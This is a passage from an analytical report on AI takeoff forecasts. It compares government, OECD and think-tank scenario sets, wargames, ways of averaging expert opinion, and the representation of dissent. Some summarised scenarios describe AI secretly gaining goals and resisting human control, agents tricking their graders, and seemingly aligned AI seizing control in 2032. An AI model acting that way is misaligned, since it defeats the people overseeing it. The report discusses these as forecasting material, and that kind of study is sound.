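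The three rates of progress correspond to different assumptions about AI R&D automation. In the two slowed scenarios, AI speeds up AI research but does not fully automate it. In the two continued scenarios, AI automates a large proportion of the research, but shortages of computing power and good data bring diminishing returns. Automated research sets off rapid recursive improvement only in Take-Off, where the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029.

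The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but very different economies. In the first, AI mostly helps workers and the economy booms. In the second, it mostly replaces them and unemployment rises to recession levels. An official can compare the two to see how much the outcome depends on AI's effects rather than its pace. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed also disagreed mainly about those effects.

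Take-Off, however, has only one version, which combines the highest capability with the lowest safety. In it, AI has secretly acquired goals of its own and resists human control, while the United States and China are in an arms race. The first edition had two scenarios with the highest capability score, with safety scores of 1 and 4. The Government Office for Science merged them because they overlapped, and gave the merged scenario a safety score of 1. The new set is therefore little help to an official who wants to plan for a fast takeoff in which AI does what its makers intend.

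### Four speeds from the OECD

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) present a set of scenarios organised almost entirely by the speed of AI progress. They reviewed research published up to October 2025 and interviewed nine specialists, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. An OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios.

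To make the four scenarios concrete, they extended METR's time horizons, among other trends. They started from software tasks of 137 minutes, which AI completed half the time, and a doubling time of seven months. They also scored each scenario on nine OECD indicators, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, where 5 is roughly human level:

| Scenario | Assumption | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Indicator scores |
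|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then no more | 4 hours | 2 or 3, as in late 2024 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 4 for language, 2 or 3 for the rest |
| Progress continues | Each doubling takes seven months | 24 days | 3 or 4 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | 5 for seven indicators, 4 for the two on robotics |

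Doubling 137 minutes eight times gives about 35,000 minutes, or 24 days of 24 hours each. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than three months to work that long. The written description of the same scenario has AI doing tasks that take people roughly a month, which doesn't match the calculated length.

In the accelerating scenario, the doubling times shrink like the redesigns in the fast version of Good's argument. If the first takes seven months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, all of them together take

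7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months,

however many there are. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary and show how much depends on it. AI would reach the abilities described in the scenario in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if each came 3% faster. It could still reach them by 2037 with no acceleration at all. Someone who expects steady progress might therefore accept everything in the description of "accelerates" except the date.

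The scores are least informative about the later part of a takeoff. The scale ends at 5, or human level, which is about where takeoff in the usual sense begins. The OECD paper includes a superintelligence variant, but most of its scores are ">5", which shows that AI has passed human level but not how far or how quickly.

In the interviews, the nine specialists answered questions about what AI would be able to do in 2030, how much human help it would need, and when, if ever, it would surpass people at most relevant tasks with little human input. None of the listed questions was about how fast AI would improve once it had automated AI research, so the accelerating scenario doesn't record what these specialists believe about an intelligence explosion.

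The people Hobbs and colleagues interviewed expected AI in 2030 to fit the slowing or continuing scenarios, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some thought progress could plausibly halt, and some thought acceleration or even superintelligence was plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even over several decades. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence couldn't rule out any of the four scenarios.

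They also give reasons for and against each scenario. Algorithms have improved so regularly that at least some improvement by 2030 seems likely, which counts against a stall. Shortages of energy and computing power, or new ideas becoming harder to find, could prevent acceleration even if AI does more of the research. These arguments are more informative than the conclusion that every scenario is plausible, which is as vague as the agreement at CSET's workshop that an explosion is "possible".

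### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also used morphological analysis, but with more uncertainties. Its team listed 25 and kept the nine that seemed most independent, each framed as a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can make the whole AI R&D process at least three times as fast, the same threshold METR used in its pilot study.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. Judging each one separately would be slow, so the team compared answers in pairs and small groups. It assumed, for example, that the United States and China would not start an AI arms race unless AI could automate AI research. Applied strictly, that rule removes 128 combinations. The rule is debatable, because governments might start racing when they expect automation, before anyone has achieved it.

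Takeoff speed was not among the nine. The team considered including a "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It dropped this mostly because it thought the main effect would be to make misalignment more likely. As a result, the combinations differed in whether AI could automate research, but not in how quickly superintelligence would follow.

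Twenty experts gave feedback on the drafts, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Davidson and people from universities, think tanks and government. The Centre for Future Generations excluded people with direct ties to industry to keep the scenarios independent of commercial interests. This also kept out current company researchers, who could have described how much of their work AI was already doing.

The Centre for Future Generations' finished set, *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, companies run short of good training data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose interest. AI becomes cheaper and more useful for particular jobs without becoming generally intelligent.

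In *Take-off*, AI agents triple the pace of research at an American and a Chinese company during 2027. By the summer of 2028 they have automated nearly all of it, and in early 2029 the Chinese company releases superintelligent agents. The intelligence explosion takes between one and two years from the tripling, compared with a month in the version the team dropped. In one ending, people prosper but gradually leave most decisions to AI. In the other, AI systems that had only seemed to share human goals take control in 2032.

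### A plateau at what level?

The three organisations describe very different things in their lowest cases:

| Set | Lowest case | What AI can do in it |
|---|---|---|
| UK, first edition, written in 2023 | AI Disappoints | Somewhat more than in the early 2020s |
| Centre for Future Generations, completed in April 2025 | Plateau | Specialised jobs such as coding, but general agents remain unreliable |
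| OECD, evidence up to October 2025 | Progress stalls | About as much as in 2025 |
| UK, second edition, June 2026 | Slow Burn | Writes nearly all code and acts as a competent assistant on well-defined tasks |

AI has already passed the OECD's stall scenario in software. The scenario has AI completing four-hour tasks in 2030, but the Government Office for Science reports that METR's measure of task length had reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper. The scenario also started from a low baseline, because Hobbs and colleagues doubled 137 minutes to get about four and a half hours, although they report in the same paper that GPT-5 could already manage 217 minutes.

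Progress since then has been faster than in any of the four scenarios. Going from GPT-5's 217 minutes to 12 hours would take 12 months if the time horizon doubled every seven months, and only slightly less if the doublings sped up by 10% each time, but it actually took about six months. METR's tasks are mostly tidy pieces of software engineering, and a model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable, so this doesn't show that AI has overtaken the stall scenario in robotics or social skills. AI could also still level off at any time, though at a higher level than the OECD described.

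The second UK edition, by contrast, builds further progress into its lowest case. A capability score of 1 still means systems "substantially more capable than those available today", and in both slowdown scenarios progress slows only after 2028. Slow Burn is much closer to the OECD's slowing scenario than to its stall. In Slow Burn, as in the slowing scenario, AI is a useful assistant with a basic understanding of the people it deals with, but it has trouble learning new skills on the job. No UK scenario has progress halting at the 2026 level. Critics of LEAP complained that its "slow" scenario also builds in further progress.

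Even Slow Burn may underestimate AI's ability on long software tasks. In the Government Office for Science's slowed scenarios, AI completes tasks that would take an experienced person days. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every seven months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach nearly three weeks of full-time work by the start of 2028, before the slowdown begins. The weeks-long coding tasks that METR reported in April 2026 also suggest that the scenario may be too low. The Office warns that it did not derive its scenarios from any single benchmark, but an official who uses Slow Burn as a cautious estimate of AI's coding ability could be planning for a level that AI has already reached.

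"Continued" progress is just as ambiguous. The second UK edition reports that the time horizon grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months, but its annex still gives a doubling time of about seven months. Starting from 12 hours, AI would reach tasks of about one working year by the end of 2027 at the faster rate and by mid-2030 at the slower one. Either rate counts as continued progress, so two people who both expect it could disagree about the date by two and a half years.

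A plateau may also be temporary. In one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, a final, very large training run succeeds in 2027 and AI suddenly becomes much more reliable. The UK team suggests that slower progress until 2030 could leave institutions more surprised by a later breakthrough. Hobbs and colleagues note that progress could instead stay rapid until 2027 and then stop. As with LEAP's scenarios, a near end date groups people who expect a later explosion with people who expect none.

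The three sets also share contributors. Hobbs, the lead writer of the OECD paper, advised on the second UK edition, and he and his co-author Docherty contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge advised on both the UK and the Centre for Future Generations sets. If all three sets describe a plateau and a takeoff, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that both deserve attention than agreement among three separate groups would be.

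### Why the writers give no probabilities

None of the three groups gives probabilities for its scenarios. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its report and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. Hobbs and colleagues also cite uncertainty, and their interviewees had little confidence in their own predictions. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods but left them out because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it.

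Assigning a probability to a whole story can mislead readers. Slow Burn includes a market correction in 2028, strong public opposition to AI, frequent cyberattacks that defenders mostly contain, and many other details. If a story had six such details, each with an independent 50% chance of coming true, all six would come true less than 2% of the time. A reader who saw "2%" beside the story might dismiss the idea of a slowdown, even if some kind of slowdown were quite likely.

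This is a reason to give probabilities for the broad claim instead of the story. Researchers could divide AI's possible time horizons in 2030 into several ranges, ask experts how likely each range is, and write one story for each. Karger and colleagues did something similar when they asked economists how likely each of LEAP's three scenarios was.

When a scenario set gives no probabilities, readers may assume that the scenarios are equally likely. A reader who assumed this of the OECD paper would give a stall or slowdown a 50% chance, because two of its four scenarios describe one. If Hobbs and colleagues had combined those two scenarios into one, the same reader would give a stall or slowdown a 33% chance.

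The two UK editions show that such counting can mislead. Two of the five scenarios in the first edition had the highest capability score, but only one does in the second, and only because the team merged two overlapping stories. A reader who counted them would conclude that very capable AI by 2030 had become half as likely, even though the Government Office for Science said that AI had "advanced dramatically" between the editions.

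Some readers weight the scenarios themselves. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it took high AI capability as its baseline. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and left out both scenarios in which progress slows. It reasoned that the important question for health care was how the country would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. This may be a sensible way to find the hardest problems, but the department did not test its plans against a future in which advanced AI arrives later than it assumed.

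The writers had made rough judgements of likelihood anyway. They discarded combinations they found implausible, and the Government Office for Science, in its first edition, listed separately the "wildcards" it considered "possible, but not likely" by 2030. Hobbs and colleagues' account of what their interviewees expected also in effect ranks the two middle scenarios as more likely than the two extremes. But their summary describes all four as plausible without mentioning this ranking, so a busy official could easily miss it.

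### Playing through a takeoff

In a tabletop exercise, facilitators describe a situation, the players say what they would do, and the facilitators decide what happens next. An exercise usually lasts a few hours. Armies and emergency services have long used such exercises to find weaknesses in their plans.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", runs a tabletop exercise about takeoff. Players take roles such as the US president, the Chinese leadership and the head of a leading AI company, and someone plays the AI systems. The facilitators begin the story when AI is close to automating AI research, and they describe how much more capable it has become as the game goes on. Players decide whether to share information, regulate or take over a company, steal a rival's model, or slow down to work on safety.

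Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when they wrote "AI 2027". The exercises could help them imagine how a president or a company might behave under pressure, but they couldn't independently support the speed of the takeoff, because the organisers had largely set that speed themselves.

Players have more influence over technology in another game, Intelligence Rising. Teams represent governments and AI companies, and choose which research to pursue and which policies to adopt. The game's designers decide which advances make others possible, and facilitators judge the results of the teams' actions. A team that invests heavily may reach powerful AI sooner, but only along paths the designers have provided.

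*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 sessions of the game over four years. The facilitators saw several patterns recur: races to develop AI made the simulated world less stable, teams negotiated international agreements that then came under strain, and unexpected crises changed the course of a game. These are the facilitators' observations of how players behaved, not forecasts by the players.

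A player's decision in a tabletop exercise reveals little about how fast they expect a real takeoff to be. Suppose the facilitators announce that AI research has sped up tenfold in six months, and the player acting as president puts the leading company under government control. Someone who gives such an acceleration a 2% chance in real life could make the same decision as someone who gives it 60%, because both are responding to the same announcement. The exercise is similar to a conditional forecast in this way, but it records an action instead of a probability.

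Players' actions do bear on one part of the disagreement about speed, which is how likely developers are to slow down deliberately. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027, for example, assumes that they don't. The likelihood depends partly on how leaders would react to danger and competition, which the games explore. But players risk nothing if they pause or race, and a researcher playing the US president may know little about how a president decides.

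Organisers could learn more about players' beliefs by asking them privately, before and after the game, how likely they think its takeoff scenario is. If the estimates rose, it would be hard to tell whether players had learned something or had just spent several hours picturing a fast takeoff in detail. Organisers could also run the same game at two speeds, with similar players randomly assigned to each. If players often reached an international agreement in a three-year takeoff but rarely in a six-month one, the comparison would show how much speed affects the outcome, but not which speed the players expect.

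## How reports represent dissent and minority views

Reports summarize experts' opinions about takeoff in a few sentences for readers who will never see the raw answers. These summaries can leave out disagreement that a survey carefully recorded, sometimes because they give only an average.

### What an average does to a split

Suppose ten forecasters estimate the chance of a sharp acceleration in AI progress by 2030. Five say 2% and five say 60%. The mean and the median, which is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, are both 31%, but nobody on the panel believes anything close to that. The median is also fragile here, because an eleventh forecaster who said 2% or 60% would move it to that number.

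Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 2% is odds of 1 to 49 and 60% is odds of 3 to 2. For N forecasters with odds o₁, o₂ and so on, the combined odds are

(o₁ × o₂ × … × o_N)^(1/N)

For this panel they come to about 0.175, a probability of 15%. Nobody holds that view either.

Which average to use depends partly on why people disagree. An official who thinks one camp is right, but has no idea which, should use the mean, since an even chance of 2% or 60% works out at 31%. The advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether people update before or after the official combines their answers. Suppose all ten people see news they think is twice as likely if an acceleration is coming as if it isn't. Each doubles their odds, so 2% becomes 4% and 60% becomes 75%. The geometric mean rises to 26%, exactly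 as if the official had doubled the combined odds. With the mean, averaging the new answers gives 39%, but updating the old average gives 47%. These differ because the news also makes the 60% camp more likely to be right, while the mean of the new answers still gives both camps equal weight.

The geometric mean can also give one person a veto. If one of the ten says 0%, the combined figure is 0%, whatever the other nine say.

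The table compares the split panel with three others:

| Ten forecasts | Mean | Median | Middle half of answers | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31% | 31% | 31% | 31% to 31% | 31% |
| Five at 2%, five at 60% | 31% | 31% | 2% to 60% | 15% |
| 1, 1, 2, 10, 24, 38, 45, 60, 62 and 67% | 31% | 31% | 2% to 60% | 17% |
| Eight at 2%, two at 60% | 14% | 2% | 2% to 2% | 5% |

Readers can use the quartiles, which mark the ends of the middle half of the answers, to tell the split panel from the unanimous one, but not from the third panel, whose members are scattered across the scale. A histogram would separate those two, because it would show the split panel as two spikes with nothing between them. In the last panel, neither the median nor the quartiles reflect the answers of a fifth of the members.

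If ten experts agree on an estimate of 31%, asking an eleventh will probably add little. If they split into two camps, each camp probably knows or assumes something that the other doesn't, and it is worth finding out what.

AI Impacts published the full distribution of answers to its question about an intelligence explosion, so readers can see that most respondents did not choose the median answer. But the distribution doesn't show why respondents gave their answers, or whether the ones who expect an explosion are also the ones who expect human-level AI soon.

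### "Some experts"

Many reports describe disagreement in words. The International AI Safety Report has done so since its interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). Its 75 contributors wrote that some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely".

Someone who gives a slowdown an 80% chance and extremely rapid progress a 5% chance fits both descriptions. The wording also makes it much easier to count as part of the fast camp than the slow one, since people can think an outcome is possible even if they consider it very unlikely. As in CSET's workshop report, readers can't tell how many people "some" covers.

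Naming the camps helps only if most people belong to one, and Toner herself fitted neither of the two in CSET's report.

Writers can also keep each person's answers together under a code or number. Forethought did this with its five interviewees, so readers can see a disagreement that its summary range does not show. Codes protect people who speak frankly, but they prevent readers from judging how much a person knows or stands to gain. A memorable remark by one participant can also seem as important as a point that fifteen others made.

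### Who may dissent from the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has formal rules for dissent. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and governments and international bodies nominate an Expert Advisory Panel to comment on drafts. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides on the content, including the final wording. Panel members who still disagree may have their views printed in footnotes or an appendix.

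In the interim edition, one of the 32 panel members, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, recorded his disagreements in two notes in an appendix headed "Differing views". In one, he objected that the tone was "excessively negative" and might leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In the other, he asked for future editions to cover AI's effects on education, democracy and the spread of information, and he called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

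Neither note concerns the pace of AI, but both show how a signed dissent lets readers check later what happened, because it records who objected, why, and what they asked for. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and wrote that it would complement other work, including the UN's, on broader concerns such as human rights. Readers of Seoighe's note can see that this edition did not do what he asked.

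The contents lists of *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) and the 2026 edition have no section for differing views. The right to dissent still applied to the 2025 edition, which the UK government (2025) said followed the agreed procedures. The summary on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, updated in July 2025, still mentioned that right. Members may have been content, won changes to the drafts, or decided that an objection wasn't worth the trouble. The procedures also allow dissent in footnotes, so a missing appendix doesn't prove that nobody dissented.

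Dissent expressed by leaving the panel can be hard to interpret. The United States had a representative on the panel for the first two editions but is not among the countries listed in 2026. Bengio said the country had commented on drafts and then declined to sign the final version. It remains unclear whether the United States objected to the content or was withdrawing from international agreements in general.

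Under the published procedures, only members of the advisory panel can have a dissent noted. Many of the people with well-known views on takeoff contributed in other roles. Narayanan was a senior adviser on all three editions and Christiano on the interim one. Davidson and Kapoor were in the writing group in 2026. These contributors were on opposite sides of the argument, but readers can't tell what any of them thought of the passages about the future pace of AI.

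In 2025, OpenAI shared test results for its o3 model after the report's writing had ended, and Bengio added a Chair's note saying that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate". He acknowledged that many experts, including him, had until recently thought one of the results was out of reach. Readers can separate his judgement from the group's because he presented the note as his own view, but sceptics had no space in the report to reply.

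The 2024 and 2025 editions also stated that their contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The page that introduces the 2026 edition has no such sentence. Its disclaimer states that the Chair, Bengio, has "ultimate responsibility" for the text, but that the text does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other individual.

The 2026 edition is much more specific than the interim one about the pace of AI itself. Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress would plateau, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and found "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". They gave reasons for each possibility, including shortages of data and energy, which could slow progress, and AI's contribution to AI research, which could speed it up. They also included the two groups' median forecasts of a threefold acceleration,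 taken from METR's pilot study.

Two labelled medians are clearly better than "some experts", but the passage omits that the groups had only eight and ten members. It also states that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%", assuming AI beats human researchers at month-long projects. That figure is for the superforecasters only. A reader could wrongly apply it to the experts too, whose estimate started at 20% and so could not have increased to 18%.

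A table in the same edition lists things AI could not do, including carrying out multi-day projects independently, under the heading "Most experts agree". It doesn't say how many experts agreed or what the others thought. Two months later, METR reported that AI agents could complete some coding tasks that take people weeks. The other experts' reasons would have been useful to a government making plans in February, at least on coding.

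### The UN panel's one trajectory

The United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members published their first findings on 1 July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). They describe their mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements.

The group's disclaimer calls the content a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "not unanimous". Almost any group of 40 people could sign such a statement about almost any document, because it would be accurate whether one member objected to a footnote or 15 rejected everything the document said about the future of AI.

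A record of disagreement would have helped most in the passage on the future of AI. Under a heading about "possible" trajectories, the panel lists developments for the short, medium and long term. The long-term list includes self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology". The panel mentions that shortages of energy and good data hamper steady progress, but it describes no trajectory in which AI levels off and gives no probabilities or dates. The section's opening summary omits the word "possible" and describes the field as advancing towards agentic networks and, "ultimately, self-improving systems".

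The panel comes closest to the argument about takeoff when it reports that AI developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code. It says this creates a feedback loop that "some forecasters expect will accelerate capability advances", but doesn't say what the other forecasters expect. It could have done so in half a sentence, as it did for deepfakes and elections, where it reported that some experts see AI-enabled interference and others contest this. The panel also lists seven examples of areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, from productivity to the environment, but the future pace of AI isn't among them.

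The panel's report handles economic forecasts better. It includes conservative estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, intermediate estimates that output will be 5–7% higher, and one scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold. The panel describes this spread as "an order of magnitude". That fits the conservative and intermediate estimates, but the increase under full automation is about a hundred times larger than the intermediate one.

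The panel then "anchors" the range with a single median from a large survey of economists and others, apparently the one by Karger and colleagues. The median is 1.2% a year, rising to about 2% with rapid AI progress. In the main text this is AI's contribution to productivity growth, but a footnote gives the same figure for productivity growth as a whole, which would include growth unrelated to AI. The median is also an annual figure, while the low estimate it is supposed to anchor covers ten years.

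In the same footnote, the panel makes its most sweeping claim about expert disagreement, that "the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, not whether AI advances". If the survey is the one by Karger and colleagues, its result applies only to economic forecasts. Economists could disagree deeply about the pace of AI progress and still produce that result, as long as their disagreement made little difference to their growth forecasts.

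A week after the panel's report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained of a "smoothed broad consensus". They argued that disagreement among 40 experts from different disciplines and regions is to be expected, and that a scientific panel is valuable because it can make such disagreement visible. They quoted the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which is stronger than the original because it implies that all 40 members objected to something.

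Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, its treatment of minority positions and summaries of its meetings. A year earlier, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed two-thirds voting and notes of dissenting opinions. The preliminary report has neither vote counts nor notes of dissent. The panel could include both in its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

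The two assessments are not independent sources. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, at least four other members of the UN panel have advised on or helped write the Safety Report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly.

### Delphi and the pressure on outliers

Organisers of expert panels faced the same problem long before AI. In the 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method to keep the benefits of discussion without letting the loudest or most senior person dominate. Participants first answer a questionnaire separately. In the usual version, the organisers then send everyone the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and ask anyone outside that range to explain why. They circulate the explanations without names, everyone answers again, and the process continues for two or more further rounds.

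The answers usually move closer together. In an experiment that Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, seven specialists estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their final ones from 167 to 360.

People might converge because they have learned from one another or because they don't like to stand out. Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant tested this around 1970 in a Delphi study of goals for teacher training. They falsely told participants that the group had rated one unpopular goal highly, and participants then raised their ratings of it. Fred Woudenberg reviewed the method in 1991 and concluded that it is very good at producing consensus, but mainly through pressure to conform.

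Conformity can still improve accuracy if the people who know least change their answers most readily. Gene Rowe and George Wright counted twelve studies in which Delphi beat a simple average of separate answers, two in which it did worse and two in which they tied. But many of these studies used questions whose answers the researchers could look up. Nobody can yet check answers about takeoff, so we can't tell whether the experts who changed theirs were the less accurate ones.

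The rule about explanations also burdens only the people whose answers fall outside the middle half. On the panel of eight people at 2% and two at 60%, only the two have to justify their answers, and they can avoid this next time by lowering them. When the panel splits five against five, the middle half runs from 2% to 60%, so nobody has to explain anything, although readers would most like to see this panel's reasons. Organisers could avoid both problems by asking everyone for reasons, as LEAP does.

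Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament barely changed each other's views and showed little sign of conformity. People who have argued about AI for years may be harder to persuade than people estimating an unfamiliar quantity. Among them, a minority view is probably more likely to be lost when somebody writes the summary than during the discussion.

### The IPCC's two scales

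The United Nations University noted in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) that people have often compared the UN's AI panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Under guidance that the IPCC adopted in 2010, its authors rate the evidence for each important finding as limited, medium or robust, and separately rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they also use terms such as "likely" (at least 66%) and "very likely" (at least 90%).

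The IPCC's separate scales for evidence and agreement distinguish situations that "uncertain" would describe in the same way. Experts may disagree because they have almost no evidence, or because they interpret plentiful evidence differently. They may also agree despite having little evidence, which should worry readers more than it usually does. Bengio and colleagues come close to using both scales, though without the labels. They find little consensus about AI's trajectory and report "minimal empirical understanding" of feedback loops from automating AI research, which in the IPCC's terms is low agreement and limited evidence. The UN panel rates neither the evidence nor the agreement behind its phrase "ultimately, self-improving systems."

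Readers still can't tell from the label "low agreement" what the competing views are or how many people hold each. The label could describe a panel split into two opposed camps or one whose answers are scattered across the whole scale. David Budescu and colleagues found that many readers also misread terms for probability, taking "very likely" to mean much less than 90% even with the IPCC's definitions to hand, and that printing the numbers beside the words helps.

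The IPCC's guidance also warns authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts, which takes little effort and records what people thought before they heard their colleagues.

In a well-known failure to represent extreme outcomes, the IPCC projected in 2007 that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the IPCC found no adequate basis in the published research for estimating them. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but the range was easier to quote than the caveat. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the emphasis on consensus had left policymakers with too little information about extreme possibilities. A forecast of AI progress restricted to what experts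 can agree how to estimate would similarly leave out the intelligence explosion, and possibly an early plateau.

### How much room to give a dissent

Critics use the term "false balance" for coverage that gives a minority view too much weight, and climate reporting is the standard example. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations explained it, although scientists were nowhere near evenly divided. A report that printed every objection at equal length could also create false balance.

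Printing the vote counts may not be enough to keep readers from overestimating disagreement. In experiments that Derek Koehler published in 2016, people saw how many economists agreed or disagreed with various statements, and some also read one comment from each side. Those who read the comments saw less difference between the issues on which economists largely agreed and those on which they were split, even though they also had the counts. A pair of opposing quotations can therefore make a 38-to-2 vote look like a dispute. This is a good reason to print the majority's arguments as well as the dissenter's, and to give the majority's most of the space.

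False balance is a problem when strong evidence supports the majority view, so it is less of a concern for takeoff than for climate change. AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 leaned against the argument for an intelligence explosion by 47% to 29%, and neither group is a fringe. Some narrower claims, such as a takeoff that lasts only hours, may be fringe views. A report could cover each of these in a single sentence that gives the number of supporters and their main reason.

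A majority can also misjudge which views are fringe. The 2009 AAAI panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, but CSET's participants later thought one worth preparing for. This is a reason to record minority views, though not to believe them, since most ideas that experts dismiss never gain acceptance. Recording a view takes little effort, and if the view lasts, later readers can see who held it and why.

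Dissent is also more useful to report when more is at stake. If two members out of 40 expect a takeoff within a year, a government may want to know their reasons even if it thinks they are probably wrong, just as it would want to hear from two engineers out of 40 who thought a dam would fail. It would have less use for a dissent about the exact date of a harmless milestone.

Members nominated by governments might use a right to dissent for political ends, but letting governments negotiate the wording can be worse. Governments approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line, as Tucker and colleagues point out, so an objector can bargain over the wording of each sentence. If the others settle for vaguer wording, readers lose the majority's clear statement and never learn who objected. Under the Safety Report's procedures, the Chair can keep the clear sentence and print the objection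 beside it, along with the objector's name.

Signing a dissent carries risks for an expert, especially if talk of an intelligence explosion invites ridicule, as one academic told Field and colleagues. A panel could therefore also poll its members anonymously, before and after they discuss a question, and publish both sets of answers. With 40 members and five or six questions about the pace of AI, the results would fit on one page.

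## How the recorded forecasts have fared

Once a forecasting question has an answer, researchers can score the forecasts. For yes-or-no questions they often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is

(1 − p)² if the event happens, and p² if it does not.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal result that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which scores 0.977², or 0.95. Specialists gave it 8.6%, which scores 0.84, slightly better but still poor. Forecasters can expect their best score by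 reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance can expect an average score of 0.16 by saying so, 0.20 by saying 0%, and 0.25 by saying 50%.

Nobody can yet score a forecast of takeoff. The forecasts of threefold acceleration in METR's pilot study come due at the end of 2028, and LEAP's panel votes on its three scenarios in December 2030. AI Impacts' questions about the two years after human-level AI have no due date until such AI exists. Researchers can only check how the same kinds of people did on nearer questions, such as next year's benchmark scores. This is a fair test of whether they understand the current pace of AI, but a weaker one of whether they understand what happens when AI takes over the research.

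### The 2022 tournament three years later

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which participants barely changed each other's minds, had 169 participants and 172 questions. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI on all three language-model benchmarks in the tournament and on the Olympiad. MATH consists of competition problems for school students, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened:

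| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would miss all four. The table is therefore closer to a record of one big surprise than of four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening.

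The participants were too cautious on the AI questions but expected too much of green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

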